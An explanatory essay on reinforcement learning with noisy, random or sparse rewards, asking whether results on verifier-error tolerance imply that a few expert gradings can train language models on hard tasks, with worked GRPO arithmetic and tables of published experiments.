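# Does reinforcement learning's tolerance of noisy reward carry over to sparse expert oversight of hard tasks?

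## How reward trains a language model, and what sparse expert oversight means

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. In the form that ChatGPT made widely known, people compare a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the scores. A newer form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs no human raters. It uses a program to check each answer and takes the result as the score, which is possible in much of mathematics and programming.

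The policy is the model being trained, and an output is one of its complete attempts at a task. The verifier assigns the reward and may be a program that compares final answers, a suite of software tests, another model or a person.

Verifiers make mistakes, but since 2025 researchers have reported that training often works despite them. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards often produced no gain in other model families. For many tasks people want help with, such as designing a research experiment, no program can check the answer, and the few people who can are busy. If a model can learn from mostly uninformative rewards, perhaps it can also learn from a few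 accurate ones. Whether that follows depends on how rewards change a model.

### From a reward to a change in the model

A language model writes an output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fix the probability of each token. They therefore also fix the probability π(y | x) that the policy answers prompt x with output y. Calculus supplies the direction in which to move the weights so that y becomes likelier. A policy-gradient method moves them along that direction by an amount that depends on the reward:

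Δθ = η · (r − r̄) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, η a step size, r the reward for y, and r̄ a baseline, roughly the reward that an ordinary output would earn. The last factor is the direction of weight change that makes y more likely. The update makes y more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the main algorithms in current use from an update of this form. They differ mostly in how they estimate the bracketed term and how they limit the size of each update.

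The probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one, so the policy cannot make every output more likely at once. If a verifier gave every output the same reward, the updates would therefore cancel on average. For the same reason, shifting every reward by a constant baseline leaves the average update unchanged, a result that *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) credits to Ronald Williams's 1992 work. A good baseline reduces the variance, the scatter of individual updates around their average. A reward unrelated to the output, such as a coin toss, also produces no update on average under this formula, so the gain that Shao and colleagues measured must come from something else.

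*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses the mean reward of a group of outputs as its baseline. The policy writes several outputs to the same prompt, the verifier scores each, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, replaces the bracket in the formula and applies equally to every token of the output. When a correct answer contains a muddled step, training therefore makes that step more likely too.

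If only A is correct in a group of four outputs, A to D, an accurate verifier gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so A's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The table adds two cases in which the verifier makes one mistake.

| Output | Correct? | Advantage, accurate verifier | Advantage if the verifier also rewards C | Advantage if the verifier refuses A |
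|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | +1.73 | +1.00 | 0 |
| B | no | −0.58 | −1.00 | 0 |
| C | no | −0.58 | +1.00 | 0 |
| D | no | −0.58 | −1.00 | 0 |

If the verifier wrongly rewards C, the update raises the probability of that wrong output as much as that of the correct one. If the verifier wrongly denies A a reward, all four rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Groups with identical rewards are common even under a perfect verifier, because the policy often gets every attempt at an easy prompt right and every attempt at a very hard one wrong.

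Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to rare successes, which matters for hard tasks. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. A lone success among 64 outputs gets an advantage of +7.9, while a success in a group that is half right gets +1. Some researchers drop the division because it favours prompts on which the outputs are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Without it, the lone success counts only about twice as much as a success in the half-right group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that this is a drawback, because a rare correct answer to a difficult question may be just the signal worth amplifying. However, the division amplifies a lone reward just as much when that reward is a mistake.

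### Measuring a verifier's mistakes

A verifier's false-positive rate a is the share of wrong outputs it rewards, and its false-negative rate b is the share of correct outputs it does not reward.

| | Verifier rewards | Verifier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | 1 − b | b |
| Output is wrong | a | 1 − a |

Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.3. A wrong output then earns 0.2 on average and a correct one earns 0.7. The baseline removes the 0.2 common to both, leaving the gap of 0.5 to drive learning. In general the gap is J = 1 − a − b, the net signal. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of noisy training on J, which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that flips a coin or rewards everything (a = 1, b = 0) has J = 0, because its rewards don't separate right from wrong. When J is negative, the verifier rewards wrong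 outputs more often than correct ones.

Real verifiers fall well inside the range. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, cites measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50.

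J alone fully describes error only when the error is random, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the output is correct. If mistakes also depend on some feature of the task or the output, such as a favoured opening phrase, the error is systematic, and the policy may learn to produce that feature.

### Noisy, uninformative and few

"Weak supervision" covers at least three situations. One is noisy reward, where every output receives a reward but some of the rewards are wrong, so J lies between 0 and 1. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, produced noisy rewards by corrupting the reference answers for a chosen share of training problems, up to 90%.

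A reward is uninformative when J is zero, which means that every output still gets a reward but the reward is unrelated to correctness. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses coin-toss rewards to test how much performance further training can draw out of a model without feedback on correctness. According to the paper, the prompt can bring out useful behaviour by itself, and some of the random updates then reinforce it. This is elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has rather than teaching it a new one. Shao and colleagues' term "spurious rewards" is slightly broader than "uninformative" because it also includes rewards that are negatively related to correctness.

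When expert oversight is sparse, most outputs get no reward from the expert, though each reward given may be excellent. An expert grading is one judgement by an expert of one output, and the grading fraction, q, is the share of outputs that an expert grades. J describes the quality of a grading, not how many there are. With q at 1%, a run of 10,000 outputs yields 100 gradings. The training procedure must either leave out the other 9,900 outputs or get their rewards another way, such as from a proxy grader, a model that imitates the expert.

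Experiments on "scarce data" may limit the number of problems but not the amount of grading. Rahman and colleagues improved models by training them on as few as eight problems, but they repeated those problems to fill each batch of 64 prompts, and a program checked every output. Their Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B run took 302 steps to reach its plateau in training reward. At one batch per step, that makes over 19,000 groups of graded outputs, more than sparse expert oversight would provide.

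### Three ways for a task to be hard

A task may be hard because the policy rarely succeeds at it. The base success rate, p, measures this as the share of the policy's outputs on the task that are correct before training. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three programming problems that the model Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The first is to write a function that adds one to each number in a list, and the last is to write one that undoes a simple scrambling of a string.

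A policy can still solve a task with a low p if it gets enough attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k outputs is correct, and for a single task with known p it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.005, a group of four contains a correct output about 2% of the time and a group of 64 about 27% of the time. The other groups contain no correct output to reinforce, however good the verifier. Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Because putting an observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate, they drew 200 outputs per problem and computed the chance that a random k of them would include a success. Rahman and colleagues measured difficulty in a similar way, sampling sixteen outputs per problem and keeping only problems that the model solved between one and fifteen times. On graph puzzles, their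 smaller models never succeeded in sixteen attempts, so reinforcement learning had no signal to learn from, and they used larger models instead.

A task may also be hard in the sense that its outputs take a long time to check. A competent person would need an hour or a day to reach a sound verdict on a research plan or a large change to a program. This kind of difficulty does not depend on how often the policy succeeds.

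On some tasks, even experts with time to spare get verdicts wrong, so the error rates a and b are above zero for the best grader available. Chen and colleagues used short, hand-written problems with worked solutions, yet Gupta and Joshi cite a later finding that 11% of those reference solutions are faulty. Other tasks are so hard that no human can judge them unaided.

A task can be hard in one of these ways but not another. Factoring a large number is hard, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. A current model can easily write a passable short story, but grading the story well is slow, and good editors disagree about it. Proposing a worthwhile experiment may be hard in all of these ways, and people most want expert oversight for work like that. A result about one kind of difficulty may not carry over to another.

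### Sparse expert oversight

In sparse expert oversight, experts grade a fraction q of the policy's outputs, on tasks where they could judge any given output but judging them all would be too expensive. The definition doesn't specify how often the policy succeeds or how often the experts err.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) is the nearest published statement of sparse expert oversight. It considers domains where human experts can still judge outputs well, but only a small number of them, either because few people are qualified or because a full evaluation takes too long. It distinguishes this problem from that of outputs too difficult for any human to judge, which has a larger literature on methods such as debate between models. In the experiments, one model wrote short stories and another wrote plans for alignment research,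 while a much stronger language model stood in for the human expert. The stronger model's independent scores for the same story had a standard deviation of four to five points on a 100-point scale.

As a baseline for how far training could go with unlimited supervision, Ye and Benton let the stand-in expert score every output, up to the order of 100,000 of them. If a human needed half an hour for each, the scoring would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, for one training run of a small model. At q = 1% it would take 500 hours, or roughly three months, which a serious project could pay for.

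The question is whether a policy that learns from many thousands of unreliable rewards could also learn a hard task from the small fraction of its attempts that experts grade. The two cases differ in how many rewards the policy receives, and may also differ in how often it succeeds and what kind of mistakes its graders make.

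## The argument that noise tolerance makes a little expert signal enough

The argument for relying on a few expert gradings combines results about noisy rewards with a claim about missing rewards. Its strongest form has six premises.

1. If a verifier's errors are random and its net signal J is above zero, the average update points the same way as it would under a perfect verifier. It is only smaller.
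2. Training with such a verifier therefore ends in much the same place as training with a perfect one, but takes longer to get there.
3. Experiments agree. Language models improve almost as much when the verifier reverses a large share of the rewards.
4. A missing reward does less harm than a wrong one. If experts grade a random fraction q of the outputs, the policy gets a weaker signal that still points the right way.
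5. On many hard tasks, experts who take their time judge well, so the gradings they do give have a J close to 1.
6. The more capable a model is, the fewer gradings it needs.

Conclusion: experts can train a policy on hard tasks by grading only a small fraction of its outputs.

Nobody named here defends the whole argument. Rad and colleagues argue for premises 1 and 2. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prove versions of premise 1, but El Mansouri and colleagues deny premise 2 for a common way of training. Much of the evidence for premise 3 comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026). Lv and colleagues also say something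 close to premise 4 in passing. They note that rewards become sparse if a verifier rewards some correct outputs and refuses others, which in their view slows training but hardly affects its result. Ye and Benton start from premise 5. Premise 6 is a conjecture that some researchers on AI oversight have raised as an open question.

### Why random error shrinks the update without turning it

Let r* be the true reward, 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. One formula then gives the average reward for either kind of output:

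average reward = a + J · r*

If the policy currently succeeds on a share s of its attempts at a prompt, its average reward on that prompt is a + J · s. A policy-gradient method subtracts this average as the baseline, and a drops out:

(a + J · r*) − (a + J · s) = J · (r* − s)

The bracket on the right is what a perfect verifier would have supplied, so the average update is J times the update under a perfect verifier. For the earlier verifier with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, and a policy that succeeds one time in ten, the baseline is 0.25. On average, a correct output scores 0.45 above the baseline and a wrong one scores 0.05 below it. Under a perfect verifier, these gaps would be 0.9 and 0.1, twice as large. A developer could undo the shrinkage by doubling the step size, but that would also double the scatter of the updates.

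J factors out only because the error is random. A systematic error also pushes the policy towards whatever feature attracts the mistaken rewards, and changing the step size does not remove that push. Cai and colleagues assume that the error rates do not vary with the prompt or the output, and that the verifier's mistakes are independent of the policy's sampling. They grant that real verifiers violate the first assumption.

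GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which noise changes too. El Mansouri and colleagues derive the full factor as J · σ / σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation with accurate rewards and σ̃ is the standard deviation with noisy ones. The table applies their formula, which holds for large groups, to three verifiers with a J of 0.5.

| Verifier | Size of update if the policy succeeds half the time | Size of update if it succeeds one time in twenty |
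|---|---|---|
| Refuses half of the correct outputs, rewards no wrong ones (a = 0, b = 0.5) | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Makes both mistakes (a = 0.2, b = 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Rewards half of the wrong outputs, refuses no correct ones (a = 0.5, b = 0) | 0.58 | 0.22 |

Each figure is a fraction of the update under a perfect verifier. When the policy succeeds half the time, the type of error makes little difference. When it succeeds one time in twenty, nearly all its outputs are wrong, and a verifier that often rewards wrong outputs keeps the spread of rewards wide. Dividing by that spread leaves an update less than a third as large as the one from a verifier that makes only false negatives. For hard tasks, J alone is therefore a poor guide to learning speed, and false positives slow learning more than false negatives do. This helps the argument for sparse grading, because an ungraded output resembles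 a false negative.

### Rate and fate

Rad and colleagues follow the effect of J through a whole training run. They group the policy's possible outputs to a prompt into a few recurring approaches, some correct and some wrong, and work out how GRPO moves probability between them. Their analysis is a mean-field one, which means that it replaces the scattered individual updates by their average. In the simplest case, with one correct approach and one wrong one, the success rate s changes at the speed

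ds/dt = η · (J / σ̃) · [s(1 − s)]²

As long as s lies strictly between 0 and 1, everything on the right apart from J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. The success rate climbs towards 100% when J is positive, has no tendency to move when J is zero, and falls towards 0% when J is negative. The size of J affects only the speed, a result Rad and colleagues sum up as "rate, not fate". They estimate that a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one, so a developer can make up for poor rewards with extra computing.

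The equation also implies that learning is fastest near a success rate of 50%, slows towards either end, and never starts if the success rate is exactly zero.

The claim about where training ends up depends on the training method. Many recipes include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as. The success rate then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. For any J above zero, this point is above the starting success rate. But El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise puts it strictly below the point that clean rewards would reach, however long the training lasts. A fixed training budget has a similar effect, because a slower run has made less progress when the budget runs out. The mean-field analysis also leaves out the variation from drawing only a few outputs per prompt, which Rad and colleagues treat as a random drift around the average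 path.

To test the predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. They drew eight outputs per problem, ran software tests on each and flipped the pass/fail results at chosen rates. Each run went through the problems twice with no KL penalty, and they repeated every setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

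| J | False-positive rate a | False-negative rate b | Held-out problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matched the sign of J, and a verifier only slightly worse than chance wiped out nearly all of the model's ability. The prediction about where training ends up remains untested, because the runs with positive J ended at different scores while still improving. Rad and colleagues take no position on where longer runs would have finished.

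Between the two verifiers with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The verifier that erred only by refusing correct outputs produced a gain of 3.2 points, against 1.8 for the one that erred only by rewarding wrong ones. The speed formula gives the same ordering. If every problem had the average success rate of 12.8%, J / σ̃ would be about 1.56 for the first verifier and 0.68 for the second. According to the theory, a verifier that never refuses a correct output removes the last errors faster once nearly every output is correct, but a policy on hard tasks is a long way from that stage.

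### Experiments that flip rewards on purpose

In mathematics, reversing a large share of rewards has done surprisingly little damage. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm in which a second model learns the baseline. The policy wrote four outputs to each question, and the experimenters reversed the rewards of all four with a set probability. They tested probabilities from 0% to 50% in steps of ten points. At 40%, where J is only 0.2, the score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with accurate rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, training collapsed. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B was about as tolerant.

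Each of these scores is the highest point on a curve, and the curves swung more on two harder tests, GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) and the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). There, a run with 20% of questions reversed peaked above the clean run, which gives an idea of how much chance contributes.

Tolerance also varied with the model. Lv and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B, which learned less even from accurate rewards, coped poorly with noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, its training collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped. The theory predicts only slower learning at that level, where J was 0.4, twice as high as in the Qwen run that reached 72.02%. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly found that spurious rewards produced no meaningful improvement in Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, or in either of the two models tested on difficult logic puzzles.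 The paper attributes tolerance to how well a model's existing abilities match the task.

For open-ended questions, Lv and colleagues replaced the flips with reward models trained on human judgements of which of two answers was more helpful. A policy trained with an 85%-accurate reward model beat one trained with a 75%-accurate model by a net win rate of only 4%, but the policy trained with a 65%-accurate model was clearly worse. Half the answers in such pairs are labelled "more helpful", so the three accuracies correspond to J values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. This experiment is the closest the flipping studies come to the sort of judgement that experts make, though GPT-4o and human raters looking at 200 questions compared the policies.

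In their mathematics experiments, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for all of a question's outputs together, because they thought that flipping single outputs would not introduce noise effectively. Plesner and colleagues compared the two designs and found that flipping single outputs lowered scores more. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and used the share of tests passed as the reward. The model scored 0.487 on 90 held-out problems before training and 0.900 at its best after training with clean rewards. The best score was 0.891 when they reversed the rewards for all of a problem's outputs 10% of the time, and 0.864 when they reversed the rewards for single outputs at the same rate. A second model, GLM4 9B, showed the same pattern, although most of the comparisons rest on one or two runs.

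The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why. Take the group from the previous section in which only output A is correct. If the verifier reverses all four rewards, 1, 0, 0, 0 becomes 0, 1, 1, 1, which changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. If this happens to one group in ten, the nine accurate updates outweigh the reversed one, and the average advantage is 0.8 times its accurate value. Plesner and colleagues prove that, in general, a flip rate of f multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2f, which is J. They add that the actual step need not shrink in the same proportion, because clipping caps how far one update may move an output's probability.

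If all four outputs in a group are wrong, reversing all the rewards gives 1, 1, 1, 1, so the advantages stay at zero and the mistake has no effect. If the verifier instead errs on each output separately, 10% of the time, about a third of such groups will contain a mistaken reward, and GRPO will push up a wrong output at full strength. Over many groups these pushes cancel, but they make the updates more erratic. Whole-group noise is therefore an easy test of noise tolerance on a hard task, where almost every group is entirely wrong.

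Even when whole groups are reversed, it is unclear how much noise training can tolerate. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, the score averaged over two late checkpoints stayed within one point of the clean 0.890 up to a flip rate of 20%, and was two points lower at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 0.814 to 0.756, while the share solved within sixteen attempts matched the baseline. The noise seems to have reduced how reliably the model solved problems more than how many it could solve. In a small trial on GPQA, the score rose from 0.540 to 0.600 with clean training and to 0.603 with 30% of groups reversed, but each figure comes from a single run.

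El Mansouri and colleagues flipped each output's reward independently, and their losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points. The table shows some of their runs alongside the others.

| Study | Rewards reversed | J | Policy and test | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | All outputs to 40% of questions | 0.2 | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 75.85% | 72.02% |
| Plesner and colleagues | Whole groups, 10% | 0.8 | Qwen3 8B, Python problems | 0.900 | 0.891 |
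| Plesner and colleagues | Single outputs, 10% | 0.8 | Qwen3 8B, Python problems | 0.900 | 0.864 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Single outputs, a = 0.3, b = 0.4 | 0.3 | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.76% | 52.56% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Single outputs, a = 0.3, b = 0.4 | 0.3 | Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.24% | 24.87% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Single outputs, a = 0.4, b = 0.5 | 0.1 | Llama-3.2-1B, school arithmetic | 65.69% | 34.98% |

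Two models of similar size and nearly equal clean scores lost 0.2 and 27.4 points under identical noise, so J can't be the whole explanation. Neither can a general weakness of Llama models, since the Llama model was the one that lost only 0.2 points. Some of the loss may come from the training recipe. Gupta and Joshi note that the main runs used a KL penalty and no clipping, and that restoring clipping in a short trial raised the score under noise by about six points.

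Experiments with wrong reference answers also count against the argument. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references rose, with measurable losses at 20–30% and no safe threshold. When every reference was wrong, the model scored 8.6% below the model trained on correct references on MATH-500 and 11.4% below it on AIME problems, and wrote shorter chains of reasoning. Gupta and Joshi note that the wrong references were the model's own wrong answers.

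That detail matters because *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), which attributes noisy labels to the scarcity of experts, distinguishes wrong reference answers that the policy can produce from those it can't. A wrong reference does active harm only if the policy can produce that answer, because training then reinforces it. If the policy never produces it, every output earns zero reward and the question is wasted. A model can produce its own mistakes, so using them as references would reinforce them.

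So premise 3 holds for some models and some patterns of noise. The strongest results come from Qwen models with rewards reversed for whole questions or groups. Performance drops more, and less predictably, when rewards are reversed for single outputs.

### Correcting for known error rates

A defender of the argument can reply that a developer who knows a verifier's error rates need not put up with the losses. Since the average reward is a + J · r*, one can solve for r*:

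corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / J

On average this equals the true reward. Cai and colleagues call it the backward correction. It has to be applied after GRPO's standardization, because subtracting a constant from every reward and dividing by another constant leaves the standardized advantages unchanged. Its weakness is that dividing by a small J scatters the corrected rewards widely around the true ones. For a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, it turns a reward of 1 into 6 and a reward of 0 into −4.

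Their second method, the forward correction, avoids the division and requires only the false-negative rate, b. It multiplies the direction of change by b for a rewarded output and by b − 1 for a refused one. For a correct output the two cases cancel on average, since (1 − b) · b + b · (b − 1) = 0. For a wrong output the average is −J. The policy therefore learns entirely by moving away from wrong outputs, which moves it towards correct ones because the probabilities sum to one. In their tests on mathematics, both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to the result with clean rewards, and the forward one was steadier under heavy noise. In one uncorrected run that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3.2-3B's score on a school science test fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

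El Mansouri and colleagues correct both the mean and the standard deviation. At a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on school arithmetic from 59.84% to 71.04%, above the 65.69% it reached with clean rewards. At a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, it raised the same model's accuracy only from 34.98% to 38.53%. Correction restores the average signal but not information that the verifier never supplied.

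Someone also has to estimate the error rates. Cai and colleagues send a language model a small random sample of the outputs that a rule-based checker has rejected, and use the share it overturns as an estimate of b. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 1,494 calibration examples, half of them correct and half deliberately made wrong. By their bound, this gives J to within about 18% or 24% for the two reward models they tried. They could make wrong answers easily by altering numbers. In a field where only experts can tell right from wrong, experts would have to spend their time giving those 1,494 verdicts. The bound grows with 1/J², so a worse verifier needs more verdicts to calibrate.

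### From wrong rewards to missing ones

Premise 4 extends the argument from noise to scarcity, and it can be stated more exactly than Lv and colleagues state it. Suppose experts grade a random fraction q of the outputs and every ungraded output receives a reward of zero. A correct output then earns a reward with probability q(1 − b) and a wrong one with probability q · a, a difference of q · J. For the policy, sparse expert grading is therefore equivalent to a noisy verifier with a very high false-negative rate and hardly any false positives. The mean-field analysis requires only that the net signal be above zero, and with a perfect expert and q = 1% it is a tiny but positive 0.01.

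One row of the table from Rad and colleagues can therefore be read as an experiment on sparse oversight. The verifier in that run never rewards a wrong output and rejects 70% of correct ones, which is equivalent to a perfect grader checking a random 30% of outputs while the rest get zero reward. The run gained 3.2 points, compared with 8.0 when every output was graded. Inactive labels waste questions in the same way, because a question whose reference the policy can never match is in effect ungraded.

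But the setup in the same row would still take a lot of expert time. Two passes through 10,239 problems with eight outputs each produce about 164,000 outputs, and experts would have to grade 30% of them, or about 49,000. At half an hour each, that is about 12 years of full-time work for 40% of the possible gain.

This problem arises whenever learning speed is proportional to the fraction q of outputs that experts grade. The policy must then produce 1/q times as many outputs to learn as much, so the experts grade the same number as before. A run that needs 10,000 gradings when experts grade everything would need a million outputs at q = 1%, and still 10,000 gradings. "Rate, not fate" implies that extra computing can make up for missing rewards in the long run, but the extra computing doesn't reduce the number of expert gradings needed, and those are in short supply.

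Any saving has to come from premise 6, that capable models learn more from each grading. Some researchers suggest that if reinforcement learning becomes more sample-efficient as models grow, so that each reward teaches more, the best way to train very capable models may be to collect far fewer labels than developers do today and spend much more on each one. Human pupils are the extreme case, since they learn from so little feedback that a school can give it carefully.

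The flipping experiments don't test this conjecture. They cover models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and none varies the number of gradings together with the size of the model. Their results on how model size affects noise tolerance, a separate question, are mixed. Lv and colleagues found the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 about as tolerant as the 7-billion one. In El Mansouri and colleagues' runs on MATH, noise of a = 0.3 and b = 0.4 lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score by 14.7 points and the larger Qwen3-4B's by 27.4.

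Extending the conclusion to hard tasks also requires the model to produce some correct outputs, because a high J is of no use when there are none to reward. Plesner and colleagues began with a model that already scored 0.487 on their Python problems, and Rad and colleagues say that training cannot create a solution to which the policy gives no probability.

Premise 1 also needs the experts' mistakes to be random, as the flips were designed to be. Plesner and colleagues tried two language models as verifiers, each predicting whether a program would pass its tests. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, the latter far below any score produced with 10% random flips. The verifiers differed in both the rate and the pattern of their errors, so the experiment doesn't show which difference lowered the score.

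Finally, the explanation Lv and colleagues give for their result limits how far it extends. They suggest that an output with a wrong final answer often contains sound reasoning, so rewarding it by mistake still strengthens useful habits. In support, they report that Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500 when they rewarded stock phrases of reasoning and never checked an answer. On their account, the model had learned most of the necessary mathematics before reinforcement learning began, and the rewards, right or wrong, mainly prompted it to use what it knew. If an expert grades attempts at a task the model cannot yet do, each reward would have to teach it much more.

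## Whether random reward teaches anything or only draws out existing ability

Random rewards are the clearest test of Lv and colleagues' suggestion that training mostly draws out what a model already knows. They contain no information about which outputs are correct, so a model that improves under them must already have had the ability.

### Five rewards for the same model

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on competition math questions, using 16 outputs per question and no KL penalty. They varied only the rule for assigning reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, which ran for 300 steps.

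| Reward | An output earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer matches the reference answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 answers that the model gave before training | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect | its answer matches that most common answer, on questions where the answer is wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | a simulated coin lands heads | 21.4 points |
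| Format | it contains a filled-in answer box | 13.8 points |

The gain from the incorrect reward is the strangest result. That verifier rejects every correct output, so b is 1 and J is negative, and by Rad and colleagues' theory the model should have collapsed. But the error is systematic, because it depends on which wrong answer the output gives. Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gain. Many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reward strengthens largely sound reasoning. To earn the reward, an output must also state an answer that the checker can read, so the incorrect reward acts partly as a format reward.

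With random rewards, the share of outputs rewarded hardly affects the final result. Shao and colleagues tried 70%, 50%, 30% and 0.1%, and the model eventually gained roughly 15 to 20 points in every setting, though at different speeds. When no output was rewarded, the model did not change. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% of the groups of 16 outputs contain any reward, and in the other groups every advantage is zero. This model can therefore gain from rewards that are both very sparse and meaningless. If a developer trained it on a handful of expert gradings and its score rose, they could not attribute the gain to the experts' gradings without a second run on equally sparse random ones. In the 2026 version of the paper, Shao and colleagues recommend routinely running such baselines as a control.

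Random reward rarely helps models other than Qwen's mathematics models. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models did not improve with random reward, though they improved with every other reward, including the incorrect one. Llama 3 models and OLMo2 models, whose training data is public, mostly stayed flat or got worse under spurious rewards. Both OLMo2 models made significant gains only with correct rewards. Smaller models benefited less from random reward, and models that had already been through reinforcement learning gained little from almost any reward. The failure of random reward on general-purpose Qwen2.5 models is consistent with the collapse that Lv and colleagues saw at a J of zero.

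The gains also depend on the test. On the 2024 AIME, correct rewards added 15.3 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, while random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2. The 2025 AIME questions are newer than the training data of every model in the study. On these, correct rewards kept a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each AIME has only 30 questions, so a gap of a point or two means little. Shao and colleagues suspect that the 2025 questions are less similar to what the model learned in pretraining, its initial training on text, so spurious rewards would have less existing ability to draw out.

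### How clipping can strengthen a habit

Updates from random rewards should cancel out on average, but Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, which limits how far updates can move a token's probability, keeps them from cancelling fully.

GRPO reuses its outputs to save computing. In this experiment the policy wrote 1,024 outputs at a time and the algorithm made eight updates from them, using 128 outputs for each. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that wrote the outputs. The algorithm tracks the difference for each token with a ratio:

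ρ = the token's probability now / the token's probability when the policy wrote it

With advantage A, the training objective for the token is the smaller of ρ · A and clip(ρ) · A, where clip(ρ) is ρ held between 0.8 and 1.2. If A is positive, the objective stops growing once ρ passes 1.2, so it no longer pushes ρ up. If A is negative, it stops pushing ρ down once ρ falls below 0.8. The table shows what happens when a coin flip determines the sign of A.

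| Ratio ρ | Push when A is positive | Push when A is negative | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | up | none | up |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | up | down | none |
| Above 1.2 | none | down | down |

Clipping therefore pushes each token back towards the band, but the band's upper limit constrains rare tokens more than common ones. If a token starts with a probability of 0.85, its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping never pushes that token down. A token that starts at 0.02 is pushed down once its probability passes 0.024. The reward only moves probabilities at random, but over many updates common tokens can drift upwards while clipping holds rare ones down, so the policy does more of what it already tended to do.

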